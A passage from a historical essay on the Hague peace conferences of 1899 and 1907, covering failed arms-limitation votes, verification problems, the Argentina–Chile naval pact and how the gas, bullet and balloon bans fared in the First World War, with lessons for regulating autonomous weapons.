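The second group of proposals would have barred states from improving their weapons. Russia again argued that constant re-equipment was expensive and that no state would need to pay for it if all of them stopped at once.

The Russian delegates proposed exact limits for rifles. A rifle would have to weigh at least 4 kg, have a calibre of at least 6.5 mm and fire at most 25 shots a minute. Its bullet would have to weigh at least 10.5 grams and leave the barrel at no more than 720 metres per second. Schwarzhoff objected that six armies, by his count, including Germany's, already had rifles lighter than 4 kg, so a measure meant to save money would force them to re-equip. He added that muzzle velocity depends on the powder as much as on the rifle, and the subcommission had already voted to leave powder unrestricted. The rate of fire depends on the soldier, so the delegates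 would have to say whether 25 shots was the limit for an average man or for the best. The proposal lost by fourteen votes to four, with two abstentions.

General den Beer Poortugael, a former Dutch minister of war, thought that exact figures were the problem and proposed a simple promise instead. For five years, states would use only the rifles they already had, and could make improvements that changed neither type nor calibre. Hull records a tie of ten votes to ten with one abstention, so the motion failed. Wehberg's list has the same ten opponents but only nine supporters. Belgium, which Hull counts as a supporter, does not appear anywhere in Wehberg's list, probably by mistake.

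Den Beer Poortugael tried once more with a version of the rifle freeze that let states with outdated rifles adopt any existing model. He estimated that re-equipping 500,000 infantrymen took three rifles per man and about $15 million, whereas improving the rifles in service usually cost little. Ten delegations voted for this version, three voted against, and eight abstained, most of them because they had no instructions. In the full commission, five of the abstainers came out against it, and the final opponents were Turkey and every great power except Russia. The freeze had more supporters than opponents, but it was useless without the states that had the largest arms programmes.

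The Russians put automatic rifles to a separate vote, which is perhaps the one most relevant to autonomous weapons. According to Gilinsky, the automatic rifle existed only as an idea and no army had adopted it. Nine delegations voted to ban it, six voted against and six abstained. The opponents were Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Britain, the United States, and Sweden and Norway. The vote weakens the argument, which treaty supporters base on blinding lasers, that a weapon is easier to forbid before armies own it. Several powers wanted to keep the option of adopting the rifle even though no army would have had to give it up.

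Field guns raised a different difficulty because some armies had recently adopted rapid-fire cannon and others had not. Freezing each army's current guns would lock the slower states into inferiority. Letting them catch up first would encourage a round of buying, as the French delegate objected, and so defeat the purpose of the freeze. When the chairman put catching up to a vote, only five delegations voted yes by Hull's count (six by Wehberg's), and one delegate remarked that the vote showed only that people had not understood the question. No delegation then voted for the freeze itself. Gilinsky abstained on his own proposal because he had meant to let every army adopt the rapid-fire gun and then stop.

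Captain William Crozier, an American ordnance officer, argued that banning stronger powders might stop armies from saving money. He reasoned that a stronger powder could produce more gas at a lower temperature, and so wear out the rifle more slowly. The delegates accepted his argument unanimously.

The naval subcommission had similar trouble. Admiral Pephau of France proposed banning only increases in calibre and any "radical transformation" of naval guns comparable to the change from muzzle-loading to breech-loading. Scheine preferred numerical limits, with a maximum calibre of 17 inches, a barrel no longer than 45 calibres, a velocity of at most 3,000 feet per second and armour no thicker than 14 inches. A Romanian colonel pointed out that a cap on velocity meant little without a cap on the weight of the shell, and that if only armour was limited, guns would eventually overpower it.

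| Proposal of 1899 | Votes for | Votes against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian specification for rifles | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Dutch rifle freeze, first vote | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Dutch rifle freeze, final vote | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ban on automatic rifles | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze on field guns | 0 | All others | 2 |
| Ban on new explosives for shells | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Ban on high-explosive shells in field artillery | 10 | 11 | 0 |
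| French limit on naval guns | 7 (Wehberg: 6) | 7 (Wehberg: 8) | 1 in Wehberg |
| Russian figures for naval guns | 7, if unanimous | 3 | Not recorded |
| Ban on submarine torpedo boats in war | 10 (Wehberg: 9), about half if unanimous | 9 | 3 in Wehberg |
| Ban on building warships with rams | 11, of which 7 if unanimous | 7 | 4 in Wehberg |

Wehberg's list of supporters of the French naval proposal omits France, whose admiral had made the motion. Adding France would bring the total to seven, the number Hull gives.

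The last three rows show a problem unrelated to checking compliance. Many delegations would agree only if everyone did. Seven of the ten states that voted on Scheine's gun limits were willing to accept them, but the United States, Germany and Italy refused, which was enough to defeat them. The seven worried that a rival would stay outside the treaty, which a state can do openly. Small states also refused to give up submarines, which delegates from the Netherlands, Siam, and Sweden and Norway defended as the proper weapon of the weak.

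The American delegates were unusually frank in opposing any limits on the quality of armaments. Crozier said his government did not want to restrict inventions that made weapons more efficient. Captain Alfred Mahan, the naval strategist, doubted that Washington would agree to limit improvements in armour plate. He also stated for the record that American forces were too small to burden anyone, and that the size of armies and fleets in Europe was for Europeans to settle.

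### What the delegates said about checking

Major-General Sir John Ardagh, director of military intelligence at the British War Office, gave the plainest warning about secret cheating. During the debate on rifles, he pointed out that a government could make a new model in its own arsenals and issue it to soldiers only when war began. The Russian delegates replied that good faith and public opinion would be enough, as they were for commercial agreements.

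Den Beer Poortugael had given the idealist's answer earlier in the debate, arguing that it would wrong the parties to imagine that they intended to break their agreement. He recalled that Francis I of France, captured at the battle of Pavia in 1525, had said that all was lost but honour, and concluded that there was "no better watchman than the nations' honor". The delegates voted to print the speech, but three powers then voted against the proposal and several more abstained.

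Schwarzhoff thought trouble would arise even among honest governments, because they would disagree about which changes improved an existing rifle and which made it a new one. "Where is the authority who would decide these questions?" he had asked earlier. To keep the promise honestly, a state would have to show its new model to its rivals and ask their permission, which he considered hardly possible.

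Schwarzhoff's problem needs a different remedy from Ardagh's. An inspector might find Ardagh's hidden rifles in an arsenal but could not settle Schwarzhoff's question, because both governments would agree about which weapons were there and disagree about how the treaty classified them. Settling it would take an arbitrator with the power to interpret the treaty, or a definition precise enough to leave little to interpret. The Russian figures were an attempt at such a definition, and they failed because existing rifles did not fit them.

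Vice-Admiral Sir John Fisher, the British naval expert, also cited the difficulty of supervision when he opposed Pephau's limit on naval guns, but it was the last of the three objections that Wehberg records. Fisher first argued that small nations, which have to rely on the quality of their equipment, would not willingly restrict new inventions. He then objected that in wars against "savage peoples" the restrictions would handicap only the civilised side.

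The order of Fisher's points does not prove much. Diplomats tend not to accuse one another of planning to cheat, so a delegate who distrusted Russia might well have preferred to talk about railways. Supervision also seemed hard partly because nobody had designed a system for it. Holls, Hull and Wehberg describe no proposal from 1899 for inspectors; the closest was the duty to publish figures that Scheine proposed. A Dutch delegate, van Karnebeek, wondered aloud whether the only effective method would be criminal penalties for people who invented new means of destruction.

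Inspection was a known technique by the time of the second conference, and two governments had used it within the previous two years. Wehberg recounts that after the Seven Years' War the Austrian chancellor Kaunitz suggested to Frederick the Great that both sides dismiss three-quarters of their troops and let commissioners from each side attend the other's reviews, but Frederick did not accept. When Sweden and Norway separated in 1905 and agreed to dismantle forts along their border, each state chose a foreign officer, and those two chose a third, to see that the work was done. In 1906 a committee of British politicians and lawyers proposed attaching "Committees of Reference" to the court at The Hague to supervise a limit on military spending and collect the statistics.

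### Armaments in 1907

Russia kept armaments off the programme of the second conference. Hull lists the reasons people gave at the time: nearly every government had opposed the Russian plans in 1899, Russia wanted to replace the weapons it had lost in the war against Japan and add more, and a debate might cause discord. The president of the conference, the Russian diplomat Nelidow, gave only the last reason.

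Public pressure for a discussion was strongest in Britain, where the Liberal government had committed itself to the cause. Britain and the United States reserved the right to raise the subject, and France, Spain and Italy were willing to discuss it. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Japan and Russia announced that they would not take part. The German chancellor, von Bülow, said that nobody had offered a "concrete, serious, practical, realizable answer". Wehberg blames Germany's opposition for the failure and credits Russia with trying to get the subject discussed, while Hull lists Russia among the four that refused. Both may be right. Russia sent its jurist Martens around the European capitals before the conference to sound out governments, and it could have lost interest when he returned with nothing.

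The 1907 conference did not discuss limiting armaments until 17 August, and gave the subject a single session. Sir Edward Fry, the first British delegate, calculated that the European states (apart from Turkey and Montenegro), the United States and Japan had together spent £251 million on their armies and navies in 1898, and £320 million in 1906. He accepted that each government had to decide for itself what its defence required. He then made the conference's only practical offer on the subject, which was that Britain would send its annual plan for new warships, with their cost, to any power that did the same, in the hope that this would help governments agree on reductions.

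Under Fry's offer, states would first find out what the others were building, whereas in 1899 the idea had been to agree on a limit and then work out how to check it. This would have answered the complaint that governments had to set their naval budgets without this information. But Fry left the offer out of the resolution he moved, which only confirmed the wish of 1899 and urged governments to resume their study of the question. Delegates could therefore applaud the speech and adopt the resolution by acclamation without promising to exchange information. Nelidow closed the matter by saying that the question had not been ripe in 1899 and was no riper in 1907.

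In another commission, a Russian colonel, Michelson, made the more indirect suggestion of a compulsory delay between breaking off peaceful relations and starting military operations. A state that could count on such a delay would presumably need fewer troops permanently under arms, but nobody pursued the proposal.

### Limits that states did accept

Between the two conferences, Argentina and Chile did agree to limit their armaments. They had been building up their fleets against each other, and on 28 May 1902, with British diplomats mediating, they agreed to give up the warships they had on order and to acquire no more. They also agreed to reduce their existing fleets to "a just balance" within a year. For five years, neither would increase its naval armaments without giving the other eighteen months' notice. Coastal defences, including submarines, were exempt. Neither could transfer ships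 to a country that had a dispute with the other.

To establish the "just balance," a protocol of January 1903 required Chile to disarm the battleship *Capitán Prat* and Argentina to disarm the *Garibaldi* and the *Pueyrredón*. It defined a disarmed ship as one moored in a basin or port with only a maintenance crew and with its coal, ammunition, light guns, torpedoes, searchlights, boats and stores removed. Either country could build a roof over the deck to preserve the ship. Rearming a ship required the same eighteen months' notice.

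The ships under construction were in Italian and British yards. Both governments put them at the disposal of the British king, who was already their arbitrator under another agreement, and told the shipbuilders not to deliver them to anyone without his order. Because a third party controlled delivery, the two rivals did not need to trust each other about these ships or inspect each other's dockyards.

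The French senator d'Estournelles de Constant, a delegate in 1899, considered the pact extremely important. Another French writer, Picard, whom Wehberg quotes, dismissed it as a set of "beautiful promises" that would not have held under pressure, because the disarmed ships could be rearmed and the unsold ones released by a new agreement. Wehberg answered that both sides had kept it faithfully. The pacifist writer Alfred Fried believed that they had started arming again once it expired, but could not confirm it. Picard is right that the pact was reversible, but this was probably part of its appeal, because a government that can leave with eighteen months' notice risks much less by joining, and its rival has time to react.

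Older limits also suggest that whether both sides want an agreement can matter more than whether violations can be detected. In the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, Britain and the United States each limited themselves to one small armed vessel on Lake Ontario and two on the upper lakes. By 1909 the Americans had ten vessels on the lakes and Canada had one. When a Canadian deputy complained about the breach in parliament, the minister replied that the agreement had been useful and that Canada still considered itself bound. The limit survived this open violation because both sides still wanted it. Under a convention of 1856, Russia and Turkey could each keep only ten warships of limited size on the Black Sea. Russia never wanted this limit, which it had accepted under pressure from the victors of the Crimean War, and it renounced the convention in 1870.

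### Whether a general limit was feasible

Writers close to the conferences disagreed about whether the delegates had missed a real opportunity. Holls, who attended the 1899 conference, thought the idea premature and doubted that an international agreement would ever limit armaments, "owing to the inherent difficulties of the scheme". He argued that governments would prepare for war until they had an acceptable substitute for it. Hull reports the same argument from the leaders of the 1899 conference, who pointed to their work on arbitration as the necessary first step. On this view the failure was political, and technical ingenuity could not have prevented it.

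Others blamed the method. According to Hull, critics complained after 1899 that the delegates had started "at the wrong end" by balancing ship against ship until they were hopelessly tangled in technical details, and that governments should first have studied the economic and political side of the question. The conference recommended such a study, but the governments never began it. Wehberg was more optimistic than these critics. His 1914 survey collects dozens of schemes, from a fixed ratio between the British and German fleets to a one-year pause in shipbuilding, which suggests he thought the right design could still be found.

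Historians have also tended to attribute the British position to Fisher's personality and to describe him as a determined opponent of peace. According to an essay published by Global Maritime History, few scholars have looked closely at what he did at the conference. His recorded objections to Pephau's motion are not especially belligerent, and the British government had announced in March 1899 that it would cut its shipbuilding plans if other powers did the same.

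The votes fit the political explanation better than the technical one, though not perfectly. Technical objections were often correct. Schwarzhoff was right that troop numbers do not measure strength, and nobody at the conference solved that problem. But Scheine's naval proposal had few technical problems, and it also failed. The weapons proposals got the most support from small states, which could not afford an arms race, and the least from the powers engaged in one. Germany was expanding its army under a law it did not want to change, and the United States did not want to restrict its inventors. Governments with such reasons to oppose limits could easily find valid technical objections.

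Better inspection would remove only one of the obstacles to a cap on autonomous weapons. Schwarzhoff's problem of comparing forces would remain. A thousand autonomous aircraft have a different military value for a country with a large army and a short border than for a small country facing a large neighbour. A state could also keep to its cap while buying more missiles or piloted drones. Schwarzhoff's question about improvements would be harder to answer than in 1899. A gunsmith could see and measure the changes that made a rifle a new type, whereas a software update might turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one without changing its airframe. Even with full access to the code, which few armies would grant, two governments could disagree about whether the result was a new weapon.

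Argentina and Chile avoided both questions by naming specific ships. That is feasible for two fleets with a few large ships, but probably not for machines that armies buy by the thousand and modify every few months.

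## Whether the Hague weapons rules held in war

The 1899 conference failed to limit rifles and warships, but it adopted declarations against the use of gas, expanding bullets and bombs dropped from balloons. The declarations were fifteen years old when a general war first tested them. After 1914 armies used gas on a huge scale and aircraft bombed cities, but expanding bullets never became a normal weapon of war. People who doubt that a rule on autonomous weapons could survive a war tend to cite gas. The ban on expanding bullets gets less attention, perhaps because there was less to report.

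### Which rules applied in 1914

Each declaration had a general participation clause, which made it binding in a war only if every belligerent was a party. In the text that Scott prints, a declaration lapses as soon as a state outside it joins either side. If France and Germany had both accepted a ban, and an ally of one of them then entered the war without having accepted it, the ban would no longer bind France and Germany even towards each other. Governments wanted the clause because they did not want to fight under a restriction that one of their enemies could ignore, but it also allowed one small ally to cancel the rule for everybody.

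Article 2 of the convention on the *Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) did the same for the revised Regulations. Which rules applied in August 1914 therefore depended on which states had ratified which agreements, and this can be determined from the dated lists that Scott published in 1915.

| Rule | Belligerents of August 1914 outside it | In force between the enemies? |
|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration, 1899 | None | Yes |
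| Expanding bullets declaration, 1899 | None | Yes |
| Balloon declaration, 1907 | Germany, Austria-Hungary, France, Russia, Japan, Serbia, Montenegro | No |
| Land war convention, 1899 | None | Yes |
| Land war convention, 1907 | Serbia, Montenegro | No |

Serbia and Montenegro had signed the 1907 convention on land war but never ratified it, so strictly speaking the revised Regulations bound no state in 1914. This did little harm because both had ratified the 1899 convention, which stayed in force among states that had not all joined the newer one, and the two sets of Regulations are nearly identical.

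The general participation clause did not release Germany from the gas declaration in 1915, because every state then at war was a party. It did make the balloon declaration ineffective. The gas and bullet declarations lapsed under their own terms in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had accepted neither, entered the war. By then both sides had long been using gas, without waiting for the declaration to lapse.

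### Gas

Captain Scheine, the Russian naval expert, proposed the gas ban after losing the argument over new explosives. An Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that every explosive gives off some harmful gas, so Scheine limited the ban to projectiles made to spread it. The declaration covers projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Some English versions, including the one William Hull printed in 1908 and one from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, omit "sole", which makes the rule look broader than it was. The word arguably exempted a shell that scattered both shrapnel and gas, because the shell had a second purpose. Gas containers that were not fired were also arguably outside the ban, since it covered only projectiles.

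Supporters of the ban compared gas to poisoning drinking water and warned that in a besieged city it would kill more civilians than ordinary shells. Captain Mahan of the United States cast the only vote against the ban in the subcommission. He argued, in reasons William Hull reproduces, that nobody had yet produced a working gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would be crueller than the weapons they allowed. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He also thought it illogical to worry about suffocating men with gas when a navy could lawfully sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred of them. The minutes that Duerr quotes record a blunter reason, that a state should not give up "means which later on might be usefully employed".

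Andrew White, who led the American delegation, wrote in his diary that he was not satisfied with its opposition to the ban but did not see how a layman could overrule the experts. Britain also voted against the ban because the vote was not unanimous, but it joined in 1907, while the United States stayed out.

The German army first tried gas in shells, at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and against the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915. Both attempts failed because the chemicals were ineffective, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders for the wind to carry. On 22 April 1915 German soldiers near Ypres opened about 6,000 cylinders along seven kilometres of front and released some 150 tonnes of the gas, according to The Trench's *After 99 years, back to chlorine*. The troops opposite had no protection. Estimates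 of the dead range from about 1,100 to more than 5,000.

Germany could defend the attack on the wording alone, since a cylinder is not a projectile. But the loophole does not seem to be why it used cylinders. Haber would have preferred artillery and accepted cylinders because the army was short of shells.

The British government answered this argument within a month. Hansard (1915), the record of debates in the British parliament, reports that on 18 May a member asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior minister at the War Office, conceded that the declaration named only projectiles, but replied that spreading the gas was "the object of the prohibition rather than the means". Each reading is defensible, and the declaration had set up no court to choose between them. A separate article of the Regulations banned poison and poisoned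 weapons, which made the German position weaker than the declaration alone would suggest.

The Germans also claimed that their enemies had used gas first. David Payne (2012), in *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*, reports German allegations that the French army began the war with 30,000 shells carrying a gas derived from bromine, and that French and British guns had fired gas at Ypres and elsewhere days before the chlorine attack. The first allegation had some basis, because France did have tear-gas munitions. According to *A Scrap of Paper* in the London Review of Books, international law at the time allowed reprisals only if they were proportionate to the offence and aimed to make the offender obey the law again. A cloud of chlorine over seven kilometres of trench is hard to describe as a proportionate response to tear gas.

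Britain released chlorine of its own at Loos in September 1915. Later in the war both sides fired shells filled with phosgene and mustard gas, which breached the declaration under any interpretation. By then each government could describe its use of gas as a response to the other's.

Later law dealt with these weaknesses one at a time. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous gases and of similar liquids, materials and devices, however they were delivered. It did not restrict stockpiles, and many states joined only with reservations, as Trabucco's Hoover Institution essay notes. The usual reservation kept the right to retaliate with gas, which made the Protocol a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, against an enemy that could not retaliate with gas. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China.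 Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks throughout the Second World War and did not use them against each other in battle.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession, provided for inspections, and removed the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. The convention has not ended the use of gas. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine and sarin after Syria joined in 2013. But most states accept the ban on possession, which grew out of an earlier rule on use that failed.

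Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can fairly cite this sequence, but it took 94 years, and the declaration may not deserve much of the credit. Trabucco thinks the gas clouds at Ypres, and the inadequacy of the law they exposed, led governments to the 1925 Protocol. However, *The Hague Conventions and Arms Control* (2000) traces the influence of the conferences on arms control in the 1920s and 1930s, and more faintly after 1945.

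### Expanding bullets

In the 1890s armies were changing to smaller, faster bullets with a hard metal jacket. British officers who had fought at Chitral, on India's north-west frontier, in 1895 complained that the new .303 bullet did not stop a determined attacker. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, made a version with the soft lead bare at the tip, so it spread on impact. The 1899 declaration bans bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose hard casing does not cover the whole core or has cuts in it.

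Sir John Ardagh defended the expanding bullet as a necessity of colonial war. He told the delegates that a European soldier would lie down when hit and wait for a stretcher, but a "savage" would keep coming, and before anyone could explain to him that he was violating the decisions of the conference, "he cuts off your head". A Russian delegate replied that this distinction went against the humanitarian spirit of the age. The conference banned the bullet by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

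Ardagh's argument does not explain the British vote. Because of the participation clause, the declaration applied only in wars among its parties, and none of the peoples Britain was fighting in Africa or on the Indian frontier could join. Britain could have signed and kept using the bullet in the wars Ardagh described, as it had been free to do with exploding bullets under the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Ardagh admitted that he would have accepted such a limit if he had not doubted whether Britain's ordinary bullet was good enough for European war either. Factories in Britain were also making expanding bullets that were not meant for the frontier. Britain relied on better weapons to make up for its small army, so the War Office most likely wanted to keep the option of using expanding bullets against Europeans and preferred not to say so. It may also have worried, though less, that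 a ban among Europeans would make the colonial use look bad too.

Britain went back to the ordinary jacketed bullet for the Boer War, which began a few months after the 1899 conference. Britain had not accepted the declaration against expanding bullets, and the Boer republics were not parties to it. The *Daily Mail* praised the government for the change. Britain joined the declaration on 30 August 1907, though its military advisers still wanted to join only if everyone did, in case an enemy had more effective bullets.

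Accusations of using expanding (dum-dum) bullets were common in the First World War. Duerr reproduces a German postcard of the period that accuses French troops of using "infamous" dum-dums. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of no proven violation in any war since 1899. They conclude that on this measure the declaration could count as an effective treaty, and they regard it as customary law. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*, lists it as in force since 4 September 1900, with no termination date. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes the use of such bullets a war crime, and in 2010 its parties extended this to civil wars.

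Trabucco judges the ban on expanding bullets more harshly than Coupland and Loye do, but the two verdicts are compatible. She is thinking of the colonial powers, while they ask whether anyone has broken the ban since. The ban did nothing for the people against whom armies were using the bullets in 1899, but it seems to have protected European soldiers well, though no army had yet used the bullets much against them.

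The declaration against expanding bullets also protected soldiers from less than its supporters hoped. Captain Crozier, the American ordnance officer, had warned that banning one construction might lead armies to adopt something crueller that the ban did not cover. Coupland and Loye confirm at least part of this. Ballistics experts now know much more about why some bullets cause very large wounds, and a bullet can comply with the declaration's wording and still inflict the injuries the delegates wanted to prevent. In 1907 the United States proposed a general ban on bullets that inflict unnecessarily cruel wounds, but the chairman ruled that the subject was closed. The United States has never joined the declaration, and it still maintains that expanding bullets are unlawful only if their makers intend them to cause needless suffering.

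### Bombs from balloons and aircraft

The 1899 declaration against dropping projectiles from balloons was nearly permanent. The subcommission had voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban after General den Beer Poortugael argued that an attack nobody could guard against resembled treachery. A week later Crozier asked for a five-year limit. He accepted that existing balloons were useless as weapons because they could not be steered and would scatter explosives on soldiers and civilians. But he argued that a better airship might strike at the decisive point of a battle, shorten the fighting and spare people elsewhere. Since nobody could yet know, he thought the ban should last only until they could. Russia proposed ten years instead, but the conference agreed to five without dissent.

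The United States has made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. The 1899 argument was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but it led to a ban that expired at about the time the weapon became useful. The ban had run out by the second conference, in 1907. While the delegates were meeting, France displayed the airship *La Patrie* at a military review, and reports reached The Hague of a German airship that could fly at thirty miles an hour.

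In 1907 Belgium proposed renewing the ban on dropping projectiles from balloons for five more years, and Britain had the term changed to run until the end of the third peace conference. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Germany, France and Russia voted against it, though Germany had voted yes at an earlier stage on condition that everyone did. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding itself while other great military powers remained free.

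Later writers sometimes understate how many countries stayed out of the 1907 balloon declaration. The ICRC's *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, a blog article that gives its author's own views, names France and Germany as the only countries to refuse. Scott's list shows that Russia, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, Romania and Serbia, among others, did not sign either. Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and Turkey signed but never ratified. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the declaration, along with China and twelve smaller states. Every party that later fought in the First World War was on the Allied side, so the ban never applied between two enemies during the war.

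Because the third conference never met, the declaration has technically never expired. It is probably the least useful arms agreement still in force.

German airships began bombing English towns in January 1915. The relevant law was in the Regulations, which prohibit the bombardment of undefended towns. In 1907 Russia and Italy had proposed a permanent ban on bombing unfortified towns from the air, but withdrew it because the delegates thought the Regulations already contained one. The delegates added the words "by whatever means" to the article so that it would include aircraft. Only the 1907 version, which Serbia and Montenegro had not ratified, contained those words, but the older text was broad enough to cover aircraft anyway. The main weakness was the word "undefended", since a belligerent could call almost any large city defended if it had guns or troops in it.

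Governments felt obliged to justify bombing during the First World War. When French aircraft carried out their first large raid on German factories, at Ludwigshafen on 26 May 1915, France justified the risk to workers and civilians by pointing out that the factories made the gas Germany had just started using. In 1917, President Wilson refused to let American airmen join in what he called "messy bombing of industrial and commercial sites". The ICRC article takes these as signs that the old principles survived under strain, but it also acknowledges that governments felt less need to justify bombing as the war went on. In the Second World War, all the main powers bombed cities. No later treaty has banned bombing from aircraft. The 1977 Additional Protocol applies the ordinary duties of distinction and proportionality to attacks from the air, and forbids treating a whole city as a single target.

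### How the land war rules came to bind every state

The participation clause stopped limiting the Regulations on land war once they became customary law. Customary law forms when states generally follow a rule because they regard it as law.

The Hague Regulations were well placed to become customary law. They grew out of the Brussels draft of 1874, which mostly recorded what European armies already accepted about prisoners, truces and occupation. Nearly every state with a large army ratified the 1899 or 1907 version, and military manuals repeated the rules. At Nuremberg, the defence argued that Article 2 of the 1907 convention released Germany because several belligerents in the Second World War had never joined it. The judges held that they did not need to decide how the article worked, because by 1939 all civilised nations had recognised the rules and regarded them as a statement of the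 existing laws and customs of war.

This made the Regulations enforceable against individuals, but only after the violations had taken place. According to H-Soz-Kult, a German site that reviews history books, German troops killed 6,427 civilians in Belgium and France early in the First World War, in clear violation of the convention on land war. Germany had ratified both the 1899 and 1907 versions.

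Governments have since stopped writing participation clauses. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the CCW, parties remain bound towards one another even when a state outside the treaty joins the war. The same would apply to a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, so one ally's refusal to join would not release the other parties from their obligations to one another. A state could still face an enemy that had not joined, a fear Japan expressed in 1907.

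### Whether every rule collapses in war

Peter W. Singer, who writes about future war, is pessimistic about limits on autonomous weapons and uses submarines as his example. According to the ICRC article's summary of his argument, German attacks on merchant ships helped bring the United States into the First World War, and American statesmen spent the next quarter of a century defending the principle that submarines must not sink such ships without warning. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered such attacks against Japan. Singer asks "what happens once submarines are no longer a new technology, and we're losing?" and suggests that promises about robots will also be broken.

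The example is a good one, and the ICRC article does not really refute it. The article has better evidence about a different weapon, the small incendiary projectiles forbidden by the St Petersburg Declaration. These worked very well for setting fire to the observation balloons that directed artillery, and pilots on both sides carried them despite the ban. But German pilots received written orders to fire them only at balloons, not at other aircraft, and British and French pilots asked for similar papers because they feared being executed on the spot if captured with the ammunition. Armies broke the letter of the rule but kept to what they took to be its purpose, which was to spare people from being burned by bullets.

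The fullest study of the question is *A Scrap of Paper* (2014) by the historian Isabel Hull (not the Hull who reported on the 1907 conference). It compares how Germany, Britain and France made decisions in seven areas of the war, including new weapons, the blockade and submarines. According to a review on Scholars Commons, Hull finds that the Allies were generally careful to stay within the Hague rules, while German decisions followed what she calls "war positivism", the idea that the needs of war call for practical solutions regardless of treaties. The law journal Jotwell singles out her account of how each side treated matters the Hague conferences had left unregulated. Germany considered itself free to act on them, while the Allies, she stresses, sincerely believed that custom governed them, which is close to what Martens had meant his clause to achieve.

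If Isabel Hull is right, the same rules restrained some governments much more than others in the same war, partly because of what those governments had done beforehand. The London Review of Books points out that Britain and France had written international law into their military manuals, while Germany had made no effort to. A sceptic can reply that the Allies also used gas, and that their blockade stretched the law of naval war a long way. *The Silence of the Law*, Eric Posner's review of Hull's book, opens with a list of recent breaches by Russia, China and the United States, which at least shows that the Allied victory in 1918 did not secure lasting respect for the law. But this evidence does not support the claim that all such rules vanish in war. The argument from Pearl Harbor concerns a rule that would have denied the United States one of its best weapons.

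### What the rules that held had in common

Military value best explains which rules held. Expanding bullets offered a modest gain in stopping power, and even this was in doubt. A Dutch delegate reported that his country's colonial troops were satisfied with jacketed bullets, which went through stockades and jungle better. Gas seemed to offer a way to break a deadlocked front, bombing reached an enemy's factories, and submarines could starve an island. The contact mines covered by the 1907 convention were similarly useful. In military value, autonomous weapons look much more like submarines than like expanding bullets, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. A narrower ban, for example on autonomous weapons that target people, might deprive armies of less military advantage and so be easier to keep.

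Fear of retaliation also mattered, and it depended on whether the victim could answer in kind. Germany had by far the strongest chemical industry in 1915 and could expect a head start in gas warfare. By 1939 all the main powers in Europe had gas, and nobody used it there in battle. The pilots with incendiary bullets feared retaliation against themselves personally more than a reply in kind. But retaliation can also end a rule, as it did after Ypres, when one breach gave every other army a reason to use gas.

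Easy detection did less to prevent breaches than one might expect. An expanding bullet can be identified from a captured cartridge or a surgeon's report, which presumably deterred some soldiers from filing down their ammunition. But Germany released chlorine at Ypres even though the cloud was visible for miles. Detection deters only an offender who expects consequences. Retaliation still depends on detection, because an army cannot respond to a breach that it has not noticed or cannot attribute.

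Precise wording had mixed effects. The bullet declaration describes a physical feature, so anyone can check whether a bullet's jacket covers the core. The gas declaration applies only to shells whose "sole object" is to spread gas, which depends on what their makers intended. Yet Germany's argument that it had not broken the declaration relied on "projectiles", a precise word. The delegates wanted to stop men from being suffocated but had described only one way of doing it. The Geneva Protocol avoided this problem by banning gas without specifying how it was delivered. The bullet ban was never tested in this way, because no army wanted badly enough to get round it.

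## How a rule on the use of autonomous weapons could be written

The closest Hague precedent for a rule on autonomous weapons is Convention VIII of 1907, on automatic submarine contact mines, which detonate without a human decision. Navies badly wanted to keep these mines, and the delegates conceded in the preamble that the state of affairs "makes it impossible to forbid the employment of automatic submarine contact mines". The convention regulated how navies lay mines and what a mine must do once it drifts. It did not ban mines, though writers sometimes describe it as a ban, and it did not limit how many a navy could own.

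### The convention on contact mines

Contact mines float below the surface, usually anchored by a cable and weight. Russia and Japan were the first to lay them on a large scale, in their war of 1904–5. Mines sank three battleships in the spring of 1904, including the Russian flagship *Petropavlovsk*. They also sank neutral merchant ships, and some broke from their moorings and drifted down the coast of China among fishing boats and coastal traders. China had been neutral, and its delegation told the 1907 conference that the mines had so far killed five to six hundred Chinese civilians, as Dunley recounts.

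Public opinion in Britain and the United States favored a ban on mines. Britain also had an interest in a ban, since it had the strongest navy and cheap mines threatened a strong navy more than a weak one. Dunley describes the British as pushing for a ban, although their proposal was somewhat narrower. It would have outlawed drifting mines and kept anchored ones mostly within territorial waters. German resistance was expected, but in Dunley's account American opposition defeated the British plan. This was a surprise, because American politicians had strongly condemned what Russia and Japan did. The US government decided that it valued a cheap and flexible weapon more than the humanitarian gain.

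The delegates settled on the following rules, most of which left a navy some way out.

| Subject | Rule | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored mines | Must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them | No deadline for navies whose mines could not yet do this |
| Anchored mines | Must become harmless as soon as they break loose | The same |
| Torpedoes | Must become harmless if they miss | None |
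| Enemy coasts and ports | No mines "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping" | A navy could claim that it also hoped to hit warships |
| Peaceful shipping | "Every possible precaution", and a notice of danger zones once nobody is watching the mines | The notice could wait until "military exigencies" allowed it |
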